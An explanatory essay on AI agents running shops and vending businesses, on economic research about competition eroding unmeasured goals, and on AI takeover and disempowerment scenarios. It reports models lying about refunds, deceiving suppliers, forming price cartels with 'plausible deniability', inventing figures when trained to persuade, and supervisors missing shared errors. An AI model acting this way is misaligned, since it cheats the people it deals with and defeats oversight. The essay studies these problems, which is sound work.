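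Claudius also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who by one customer's estimate made up 99% of its customers. Suppose a snack costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3. The shop earns 60 cents on it at full price, but loses 15 cents with the discount. When the customer pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

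Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, Claudius neglected profit to please customers, and might have scored well on a customer satisfaction survey. Amazon's and Meituan's systems, by contrast, optimised a metric at the expense of people's interests.

Claudius also failed in ways unrelated to generosity. Over two days, it invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, then promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this.

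### An AI chief executive

In the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Claudius on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and gave it better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on its customers and collect payment before ordering. It opened shops in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare, according to Anthropic's report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025).

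Claudius also got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set it targets such as selling 100 items in a week. In one message Seymour praised Claudius for revenue of $408.75, or 208% of target, and listed sales of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000. Seymour gave the gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low.

Seymour's main job was to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the whole price. An example with invented figures shows why the fall in discounts was a poor measure of success:

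| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 50 at $4 each = $200 | 10 at $4 each = $40 |
| Refunds | 5 at $20 each = $100 | 15 at $20 each = $300 |
| Total given away | $300 | $340 |

Seymour, the agent acting as the shop's chief executive, rejected more than 100 requests from another agent, Claudius, to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have made money despite its chief executive. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

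Both agents ran on the same underlying model, which limited how many of the other's mistakes one could catch. If Claudius accepts one bad request in ten, a supervisor that independently misses one bad decision in ten would reduce that to one in a hundred, but a supervisor that misses exactly the same bad requests as Claudius would leave it at one in ten.

In one such shared mistake, an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for delivery in January, and both agents were ready to sign. Another employee then told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

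Fixed procedures helped more than supervision did. The new instructions made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. A third agent that handled only custom merchandise also did well, perhaps because its job was clearly separate. Some of the improvement also came from Anthropic's staff, who had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

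Reporters at the Wall Street Journal took over a machine in their newsroom. It went bankrupt after they talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At one point, a forged document announced that the company's board had suspended Seymour's powers, and Seymour complied.

### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs had seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Because real shops are slow to test and hard to compare, the company compares models in a simulation called Vending-Bench.

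In the second version, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The agent is scored only on its money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 million to 100 million tokens, the Japanese site TechFeed reports.

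| Model | Released | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |

The first two figures come from *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, and the third from TechFeed. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, so Opus 5 made less than a fifth of that. A low score can therefore simply mean that an agent bought badly or lost track of its stock.

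A final balance is simpler than the measures real firms use, and it leaves out anything that happens after the last day. If the last day is 31 December and a customer asks for a $3 refund that day, refusing leaves the score $3 higher, although a real shop might lose that customer's purchases in January.

### Refunds, suppliers and price agreements

When Claude Opus 4.6 set its record, it falsely told a customer that it had processed a refund. It also deceived suppliers about its purchase history and tried to coordinate prices with competitors. Opus 5 later beat that record. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented rival bids to show suppliers, ignored refunds and broke truces with other agents.

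The conduct towards competitors occurred in Vending-Bench Arena, a variant in which several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. In one test, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. According to Futurism, it also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, denied having done so months later in the simulation, and sold chocolate at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

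A simple example shows why an agent that maximises its balance would both make such agreements and break them. Suppose two machines share 100 customers a week for water that costs $1 a bottle, and everyone buys from the cheaper machine. The table gives the first machine's weekly profit:

| | Rival charges $3.00 | Rival charges $2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| First machine charges $3.00 | $100 | $0 |
| First machine charges $2.50 | $150 | $75 |

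If both machines keep to the agreed price of $3, each makes $100 a week instead of $75. But whichever cuts its price first makes $150 that week, so each can gain by breaking the agreement. Customers pay $50 a week more while the agreement lasts, and this cost doesn't appear in either machine's balance.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports results for another Claude model, Fable 5. In five Arena runs against Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12.

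The samples are small, and if the two models were equally likely to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, so it had more chances to propose coordination. But the share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

Agents write out some of their reasoning before they act, and Andon Labs can read it. In one run Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run it considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Ignorance of the rule therefore can't explain what it did, though it might explain the onion contract.

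### Does misconduct raise the score?

A final balance doesn't show how much of the money came from deception. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors. It also joined fewer cartels, and Andon Labs found none of the deceptive behaviour it had reported in earlier models. Honesty may not explain the lower earnings, because Fable 5 went back to some of that deceptive behaviour and still scored below the older Opus 4.7. In the Arena, Fable 5 came last, behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

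GPT-5.5 had already beaten Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports Sam Altman's claim that it won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman's company makes GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon Labs' results. Refusing to join a cartel may even have helped GPT-5.5, since an agent outside the cartel can charge slightly less than its members and take their customers.

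Opus 5's record of $11,182 came from the test without competitors, so price agreements and broken truces can't explain it. In an Arena round that July, it finished second with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400, according to TechFeed. A few days later, the site relayed an article with the claim in its headline that Opus 5 had colluded with rivals to win. Anthropic had just described the model as the least deceptive of its recent ones, which could be true across many tests even if it behaved badly in this one.

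These results show that an agent can do well without lying or fixing prices. Because the models differ in skill as well as conduct, the results don't show how much worse a particular model would do if it gave up those practices.

### A shop and a café with human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on a Claude model. Luna was told to run a retail business and manage its two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

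Luna found decorators online, briefed them by phone, and paid and reviewed them. It interviewed applicants for the shop jobs, but didn't always tell them it was an AI. When one applicant said its camera was off, Luna replied that it had no face. Staff get their tasks through Slack. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle and at first scheduled too few people for the weekend rush.

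Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay, so an error by Luna shouldn't cost them wages. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the payment. When it opened the shop, Andon Labs wrote in a statement quoted by Fortune that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added that this was true "for now".

That August, Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written a lateness policy but forgotten it, and needed a reminder before it acted, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Most bosses would object to someone who is late that often, so the decision isn't surprising. But Luna's enforcement was less predictable than Amazon's in DuPont, where software and a manager applied a rule almost without exception. Employees can't easily tell what a manager will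 tolerate when it can forget its own policy.

The shop lost about $13,000 early on, and Luna estimated that it needed to earn roughly $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day, and two full-time staff at an assumed $20 an hour would add nearly $230. The estimate is reasonable if the $500 is what remains after paying for the goods, but far too low if it is total sales. In September a visitor from the news site SFGate found no customers, and the shop was still losing money.

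Andon Labs may not mind much if the shop loses money. Its founders told Observer that they want to learn what an AI manager can and can't handle, and use this to improve their tests. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, describes the shop as having no clear reason to exist except as marketing for Andon Labs. The shop could serve either purpose at a loss, so its accounts are a poor guide to whether the experiment succeeded.

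The company also opened a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona, which advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, but dropped the idea when they explained that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) also reports that Mona ordered 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes because fresh ones spoiled too quickly. The tinned tomatoes would have reduced spoilage, but the café needed tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's odder purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

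### Orders and pressure

The agents in Vending-Bench cheated customers without being told to. When a manager orders an agent to break a rule, the manager is the obvious person to stop. But when the manager only insists on meeting a numerical target, the agent itself chooses to break the rule, and the manager may never find out.

A late-2025 benchmark on "outcome-driven constraint violations" distinguishes agents that break a rule because they are ordered to from agents that break it to meet a target. In each scenario, a performance indicator conflicts with a rule. For example, an agent might schedule deliveries for a firm that wants 95% of them on time and also requires drivers to take rest breaks. In one version, a manager orders the agent to schedule work through the breaks. In the other, the manager says only that the contract depends on reaching 95%. An agent that refuses the order in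 the first version but skips the breaks in the second would pass a test of whether it refuses bad orders, but would still be unsafe to use.

Like NaviHealth's length-of-stay target, Vending-Bench resembles the second version. But a language model, unlike a case manager, has no job to lose, so its response to pressure must come from its training and instructions. Andon Labs argues that models misbehave when their training environments have rewarded misbehaviour, but its simulations can't confirm this because they show only how models behave after training.

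### How much carries over to a real business?

The simulations give an agent unusually little reason to care about anyone else, because the score counts only money and the customers aren't real. Fable 5 sometimes referred to this, reasoning in one case that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model that treats people fairly when it believes they exist might therefore behave better in a real shop.

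Anthropic's guidance to its models may encourage this distinction. The company has told Claude that exploiting a mistake in a training environment is generally acceptable, but has also warned that such environments can be hard to tell apart from real use. An agent that mistakes a real shop for a test could cheat real customers.

Knowing that it is in a simulation also does not explain everything Fable 5 did. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, although that would not have hurt anyone either. Andon Labs speculates that the model may be more likely to avoid misconduct that is easy to detect than misconduct that does serious harm. If so, owners have most reason to worry about conduct that leaves little trace, such as a hint to a competitor about prices.

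The agents running real shops have shown little of the ruthlessness seen in the simulations. Claudius gave too much away, and Luna and Mona mostly ordered the wrong things. This is only mildly reassuring, because Claudius ran on older models than those that formed cartels, and none of the shops faced a rival agent. Anthropic also raises the concern that, in an economy with many such businesses, agents built on similar models could all go wrong for the same reasons.

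Better instructions change some behaviour. In the office shop, they reduced unwise discounts and eventually stopped the all-night conversations. Anthropic also asks Claude to comply when explicitly told not to use unintended exploits, so adding a sentence about honest dealing to the instructions might have a large effect. Andon Labs could test this by running the same model with and without that sentence, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the balances and the number of lies.

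Counting the lies would be harder than comparing the balances, because someone has to read the messages. An owner who receives 3,000 to 6,000 of them a year will probably leave that to another program. A program built on the same model as the agent might miss the same things, as Seymour did.

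## Whether competition drives out goals that are not measured

Warehouse managers can set a pace that leaves workers time to pad glass items, and the owner of an AI-run shop can tell the agent to deal honestly with suppliers. Either choice may cost money. If rivals don't bear the same cost, competition might force the firm to give up the goal or close, whatever its managers want. Economists have disagreed about this since at least 1950.

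### The argument that markets select for profit

The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets select firms by their profits, whatever those firms intend. "Those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear," he wrote, in a passage that Dutta and Radner (1999) quote in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that economists could assume firms maximise profit because firms that behave otherwise tend to lose resources. If he was right, a goal that costs money and brings none in can't last in a competitive market. Alchian, by contrast, thought a firm only had to do better than its rivals, so a wasteful firm could last among others that wasted more.

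Competition can also change how an owner behaves long before bankruptcy, as Shleifer (2004) explains in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* He assumes that owners value ethical conduct and will pay more for it when they are richer. If rivals cut their costs unethically, the market price falls, which lowers the owner's income and makes him less willing to pay for ethical conduct.

Child labour is one of Shleifer's examples. Suppose a shoe factory that employs only adults makes 100,000 pairs a year at $8 each and sells them for $10. Hiring children would cut the cost to $7 a pair, so by refusing, the owner gives up $100,000 of a possible $300,000 profit. Then his rivals hire children and the price drops to $8.50. Refusing still costs him $100,000, but that is now two-thirds of the $150,000 he could earn, up from one-third. If the price falls below $8, he can't stay in business without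 hiring children.

Shleifer expects protests to work better on a company like Nike than on a subcontractor, because Nike's brand earns it extra profit and the subcontractor has nothing to spare. He doubts that consumers will solve the problem on their own, since most want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them. He still thinks competition probably improves conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer societies pay for better behaviour and for enforcing it. His article gives examples instead of measurements, so it can't show whether this effect outweighs the pressure competition puts on firms to behave badly.

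Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, applies the idea of selection to any contest that ranks people by a proxy, such as scientists by their publications. In his computer model, people with low scores risk elimination. Copies of the winners, with small random changes in their working practices, replace those who are eliminated. Practices that raise the score can therefore spread even if nobody adopts them to raise it.

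He represents the proxy and the goal as two directions with an angle between them. The cosine of the angle measures how much a practice aimed purely at the proxy advances the goal. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so the practice advances the goal half as much as it advances the proxy. At 90 degrees the practice has no effect on the goal, and at 120 degrees it harms the goal.

Corruption in the model settles at a fairly stable level, despite the word "inevitable" in the paper's title. That level depends on how much information the proxy carries about the goal and how strongly people want to do their jobs well. The model assumes that people want this, so it can't show that the desire would restrain them in practice.

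### How competition for talent raises bonuses

Firms compete for staff as well as customers. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Bonus Culture*, show how this can push bonuses for measured work too high, even for the firms that pay them. In their model, a worker divides effort between a measured task such as sales, *b*, and an unmeasured one such as cooperation or care over risk, *a*. Bénabou and Tirole's 2015 slides on the model write the worker's payoff as

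*v* × *a* + *y* × (θ + *b*) + *z* − C(*a*, *b*)

Here *y* is the bonus for each unit of measured output, *z* is fixed pay, θ is the worker's talent for the measured task, and C is the cost of effort. Workers do the unmeasured task only for *v*, the satisfaction they get from it.

As an invented example, suppose a unit of measured output is worth 10 to the firm and a unit of unmeasured work is worth 12. Let *v* be 5 and the cost of effort be *a*²/2 + *b*²/2 + *ab*/2, so that work on either task makes the other more tiring. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then gives a best bonus rate of 10 − 12 × ½ = 4, at which a worker puts 4 units of effort into the unmeasured task and 2 into the measured one.

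Now suppose that one worker in four is talented and produces 2 more units of measured output than the others for the same effort, but employers can't tell who is talented. Each talented worker is worth 20 more to a firm but earns only 8 more in bonuses. Rival firms will therefore offer talented workers up to 12 extra in fixed pay. But ordinary workers can sign the same contract and collect the extra pay too.

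A firm can discourage them by raising the bonus rate. This moves part of the extra pay out of the fixed salary, which anyone can collect, and into the bonus for the 2 extra units, which only talented workers produce. A higher rate also draws effort away from the unmeasured task, and the cost of that makes the contract less attractive to ordinary workers:

| Bonus rate | Extra fixed pay in the contract | Cost of misdirected effort | Ordinary worker's gain from signing |
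|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.7 | 9.3 |
| 6 | 8 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Competing firms end up at a rate of 7, the lowest that keeps ordinary workers away. Talented workers then put 6 units of effort into the measured task and only 2 into the unmeasured one, half as much as before. Counting output, effort and job satisfaction, the firm and the worker together are worse off by 6. But a firm that went back to a rate of 4 would either lose its talented staff or overpay the ordinary workers who applied.

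A *monopsony*, a single employer with no rivals for staff, makes the opposite mistake and sets ordinary workers' bonus rate too low. It doesn't have to bid for talented workers, but they can always take the contract meant for ordinary workers and earn its bonus on their 2 extra units. To make that less rewarding, the employer cuts the bonus rate in that contract, in this example from 4 to 3.5, and ordinary workers then put too little effort into the measured task. The loss is 0.5 for every four employees, compared with 6 under competition.

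The ranking reverses if unmeasured work is worth little to the firm. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a moderate level of competition produces the best outcome.

The effect of competition also depends on which differences between workers employers can't see. In the main version of the model, workers differ in their talent for the measured task but care equally about the unmeasured one. When Bénabou and Tirole assume instead that workers are equally talented but differ in conscientiousness, competition does no harm and may help.

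A legal cap on bonuses at the best rate, 4 in the example, would solve the problem in the main version. But it could make things worse if firms then competed for talent in less efficient ways, such as letting staff take outside work.

Bénabou and Tirole cite evidence that competition raises performance pay. After two rounds of deregulation in American banking, for example, variable pay rose and fixed pay fell, as the model predicts. As banks competed with hedge funds for staff, the share of major investment banks' revenue from trading on their own account grew from under 20% in 1998 to 45% in 2006. There is less evidence that competition drew effort away from unmeasured work, which is hard to track because it isn't measured. The model also fits bankers better than warehouse pickers, since Amazon's warnings to its slowest workers aren't meant to attract faster ones.

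### The argument that firms have room to choose

Dutta and Radner put Friedman's claim into a mathematical model and reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, a firm that maximises profit is certain to fail eventually, while some other firms may last for ever.

Profit here means the present value of everything a firm can expect to pay out. If each extra dollar kept in the business earns less than the one before, a profit-maximising owner lets reserves grow only to a certain ceiling and pays out the rest. Eventually, a run of losses wipes out those reserves. An owner who always pays out less than the firm earns on average can build up reserves without limit.

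If the first firm has a 1% chance of ruin every year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. If the second firm starts with the same risk, but its growing reserves cut that risk by a tenth each year, it has about a 90% chance of never failing.

The second firm must still attract investors. If a business could return 12% a year and investors will accept 8%, the owner could use the difference for reserves or for a slower and safer pace of work. A business that could return at most 8% has nothing left over, so in the model only a profit-maximising owner could get it funded.

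This is a good argument against the claim that only profit-maximisers survive. It is a weaker argument that firms with broader goals do, because the firms that last in the model are the ones that build up reserves, and they need not treat anyone well. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, argues that a firm with market power may outlast its rivals by giving up some profit in a way that hurts them more. A platform might do this in a price war.

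Firms can pursue broader goals without spare profit if somebody is willing to pay for them. This is an old idea. Dewatripont and Tirole, in a paper on the morality of markets, note that Hume and Montesquieu saw markets as a source of trust between strangers. Customers can leave a shop that cheats them, and staff may work better for an employer that treats them well, as they seem to have done in Gap's trial of steadier hours. Owners may accept a lower return, as driver co-operatives do by taking a smaller commission. But customers can reward only what they notice, and the best evidence on how much that matters comes from hospitals.

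### English hospitals under two sets of rules

England's National Health Service has tried competition between hospitals twice. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities and some family doctors, and could negotiate their prices. Buyers knew the prices and waiting times, but hospitals' death rates weren't public until 1999.

The multitask problem can apply to a whole hospital. In *Competition and Quality*, Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage (2008) compared hospitals with many nearby rivals to hospitals with few, as the government first encouraged competition and later discouraged it. Competition shortened waiting times but raised the share of patients who died after a heart attack. They conclude that hospitals facing competition sacrificed quality that buyers couldn't see to improve waiting times, which were visible to buyers.

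From 2006, patients could choose where to have planned treatment. The government fixed the price of each treatment, so a hospital could no longer win patients by being cheaper. The government also published more information about quality.

Two studies of this reform used difference-in-differences, as did the study of AI quotas. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Zack Cooper and colleagues, 2011) found that heart-attack deaths fell faster after the reform in places with more competition. *Death by Market Power* (Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, 2013) found a similar result, and also found that patients in more competitive areas had shorter stays at no extra cost.

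Allyson Pollock and colleagues disputed such findings in The Lancet in 2011. One objection is that people having a heart attack go to hospital as emergencies and don't compare hospitals first, so it isn't obvious how patient choice could have saved them. The researchers who reported the findings reply that heart-attack deaths indicate how well a hospital is run overall. Because these patients are emergencies, the results also can't be distorted by sicker patients choosing better hospitals.

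That answer is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Hospitals with many rivals are mostly in cities, so if emergency heart treatment improved faster in cities for some other reason, the improvement would look like an effect of competition under this method.

The contrast between the two periods fits the idea that competition protects quality when buyers can see it, but doesn't prove it, because prices and information changed at the same time. With prices fixed, hospitals might have competed on quality even if the government had published little about it.

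### Lenient emissions tests

Competition can undermine a goal even when customers can see the result, as vehicle inspection shows. In New York State, private garages test cars for emissions, and the state limits what they can charge. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues, analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

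Drivers can see whether their car has passed, but their goal differs from that of the state, which requires the tests to keep the air clean for everyone. Giving drivers more information wouldn't help, and might make it easier for them to find a lenient garage.

These studies suggest that competition tends to protect a goal if the people choosing between rivals can observe it and want it themselves. In the 1990s, the NHS's buyers presumably wanted patients to survive but couldn't see which hospitals did best. New York's drivers could see the result, but they wanted their cars to pass. Food delivery may meet neither condition, since customers see when their food arrives but not whether the rider ran red lights, and they bear little of the risk.

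### Language models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and gave them three kinds of writing task:

- sales pitches based on product descriptions from Amazon;
- campaign statements based on the biographies of real candidates;
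- social media posts based on news articles.

El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, commented on them and picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, "text feedback", the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

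They compared the trained models with the untrained originals on new items, and used GPT-4o to check the texts for problems. The table shows some results for text feedback. An untrained model would win 50% of comparisons against itself.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Problem | Share of texts before | Share of texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
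| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Figures not in the source | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Figures not in the source | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Figures not in the source | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Problems increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem that El and Zou checked. The exception, in the last row, is Llama, which became more popular while inventing fewer figures. In one post about a bombing, a model trained with text feedback gave the death toll as 80, but the source article said at least 78.

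The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing a "6.3% increase in sales" with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing from a different training method. The version of Llama that gained 6.3 points had only 5.7% more misrepresentation, and the version with 14% more gained 5.9 points. These gains are in head-to-head preferences, not actual purchases.

In that second version, the 14% rise amounts to about three extra misleading pitches per thousand. Even if each won every comparison instead of half, they would account for less than 0.2 points of the 5.9-point gain. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of deception, most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. By the same calculation, deception could explain at most 1.6 of the 7.5 points for Qwen's posts. Training made the models somewhat less reliable, but there is little sign that they needed to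 deceive people to win.

The checks were also crude. The disinformation check flagged any number that wasn't in the source, even if it was true. GPT-4o's labels matched human judgements on 88 of 100 examples. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts, misrepresentation and populist language rose again. On average, though, invented figures in campaign statements didn't increase, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

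Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches. When 38 participants compared pitches for 49 products, they chose its version 520 times out of 925 (56.2%). At the rates in the table, only one or two of the 49 pitches would have been misleading, so this test provides very little evidence about whether people reward deception.

El and Zou describe their results as the effect of market competition, but they didn't vary the amount of competition. A later experiment suggests that such effects can occur without a rival. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to act as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and tried to persuade a single simulated juror, with no opponent. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief in guilt moved.

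With a sceptical juror who started at a 10% probability of conviction, training raised the smaller model's average result from 59% to 96%. Its false claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Some honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from invention. Some invented claims may have been mistakes, because the models often failed to recognise their own false claims. The best results came from combining guidance on acceptable methods, some training on honest examples and a penalty for misconduct.

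Other experiments suggest that neither training nor lying always has the expected effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no clear change in behaviour after 50 steps of a similar kind of training, half as many as Wei and colleagues used. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents bid against each other for work. Agents given explicit permission to deceive did so more often, but it didn't help them win. The better-performing models without extended reasoning won 66% of the time with permission and 80% when the instructions didn't mention deception.

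In El and Zou's experiment, the simulated customers chose between two pitches and had no independent way to check them, much like the NHS's buyers in the 1990s. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which might reduce the problem. Repeating the training with customers who can also read the original product description could test this.

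## The production web: a scenario of companies run by automated managers

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch tells several versions of a story he calls the production web, in which software can run almost any company well. The story ends in human extinction, although nobody in it wants that and no single machine causes it.

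The scenario begins with competing technology firms selling a "management assistant" that analyses a company's cash flows, messages and workflows, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also direct their staff and settle disputes. Companies that hand over more decisions negotiate faster and close more deals, so companies that keep people in charge fall behind and then automate too.

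Over time, the most automated companies come to trade mainly with one another. They work in materials, construction, utilities and a new kind of robotic manufacturing, and together they can make almost anything without outside suppliers. One of them develops software that improves the management assistant. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

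Each company's objective is roughly to maximise production in its industry. Its actual objective function is a huge network of parameters that nobody can read, tuned during training to produce good business results. Goods become plentiful and cheap, which makes it hard to argue in court that the companies are harming anyone. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone sees the problem, people depend on the companies' facilities and can't shut them down. Production then uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

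In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and countries with loose rules attract the automated companies until stricter countries relax theirs or decline. A fourth takes only a couple of years and starts with programs that trade a new digital currency. All four end the same way because of competition, which Critch compares to the pull that keeps a group together on a walk to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

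### Which steps have happened

The early steps of the story resemble things that firms already do, but the later ones have little or no precedent:

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software assigns work and makes routine decisions | Observed | Warehouses, ride-hailing, food delivery and shop schedules |
| Firms that keep people in charge fall behind | Plausible | Rival delivery platforms pushed each other to go faster, but agents in charge of whole shops have often lost money |
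| Regulators lose track of what firms are doing | Plausible | Amazon told a Senate committee little about how it sets work rates |
| Automated firms trade mainly with each other | Conjectural | Agents have traded with rival agents in simulations |
| The firms need no human staff | Conjectural | AI-run shops still depend on people for physical work |
| Owners and governments can't stop them | Conjectural | So far they can: Gap's managers overrode their software, and Amazon withdrew its token ranking |
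| Production uses up what people need to live | Conjectural | None |

If the first three steps happen and each of the last four has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 1 in 16 chance of coming true. This calculation underestimates the chance of the final outcome if several routes lead to it, which is why Critch tells more than one version. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that rival societies would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He based this estimate on personal judgement, not a model.

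### Getting better at what can be measured

Critch's story depends on profitable software drifting away from what people want. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had suggested why this could happen two years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that trial and error works best for goals with quick, measurable results. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, software can test thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the advice was good.

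Machine learning widens this gap by testing far more options than people can. It may become much better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime, and better at raising reported life satisfaction than at improving lives. Christiano expects people to notice at first and fix the proxies. As the systems grow more complex, however, fixing the proxies also becomes too hard for people, so they hand it to software, which needs its own measurable objective. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Because people really do get richer for a while, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

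He also warns that training could produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems would behave well as long as this brought them more influence, and stop doing so once people could no longer recover from losing their help.

The first part of this account, in which proxies drift, is well documented. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe how Google used hours spent watching YouTube as a proxy for viewers' happiness. A former YouTube engineer says this favoured conspiracy theories, because people who believe that other media are lying keep watching. When English hospitals had a target for waiting times in emergency departments, official figures showed that they saw 90% of patients within four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they had been seen in that time. In both cases, people found the problem by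 looking beyond the measure. Christiano's claim that people will eventually be unable to do this remains conjectural.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Economies and governments serve people to some extent, even if proxies drift easily. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this is partly because economies and governments depend on people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. Firms need staff who are fit to work and customers with money, while states need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence protects people even when they don't vote, strike or boycott. If AI can do people's work, it could weaken both this dependence and the power of strikes and boycotts.

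Competition is one reason firms might make the switch. Kulveit and colleagues add that a firm can copy software cheaply, whereas training a person takes years. Minimum wages and payroll taxes apply only to human workers. People may also stop training for jobs they expect software to take, which would make the software harder to do without.

They distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off through share ownership or state payments but control a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to afford basic needs because AI-run firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

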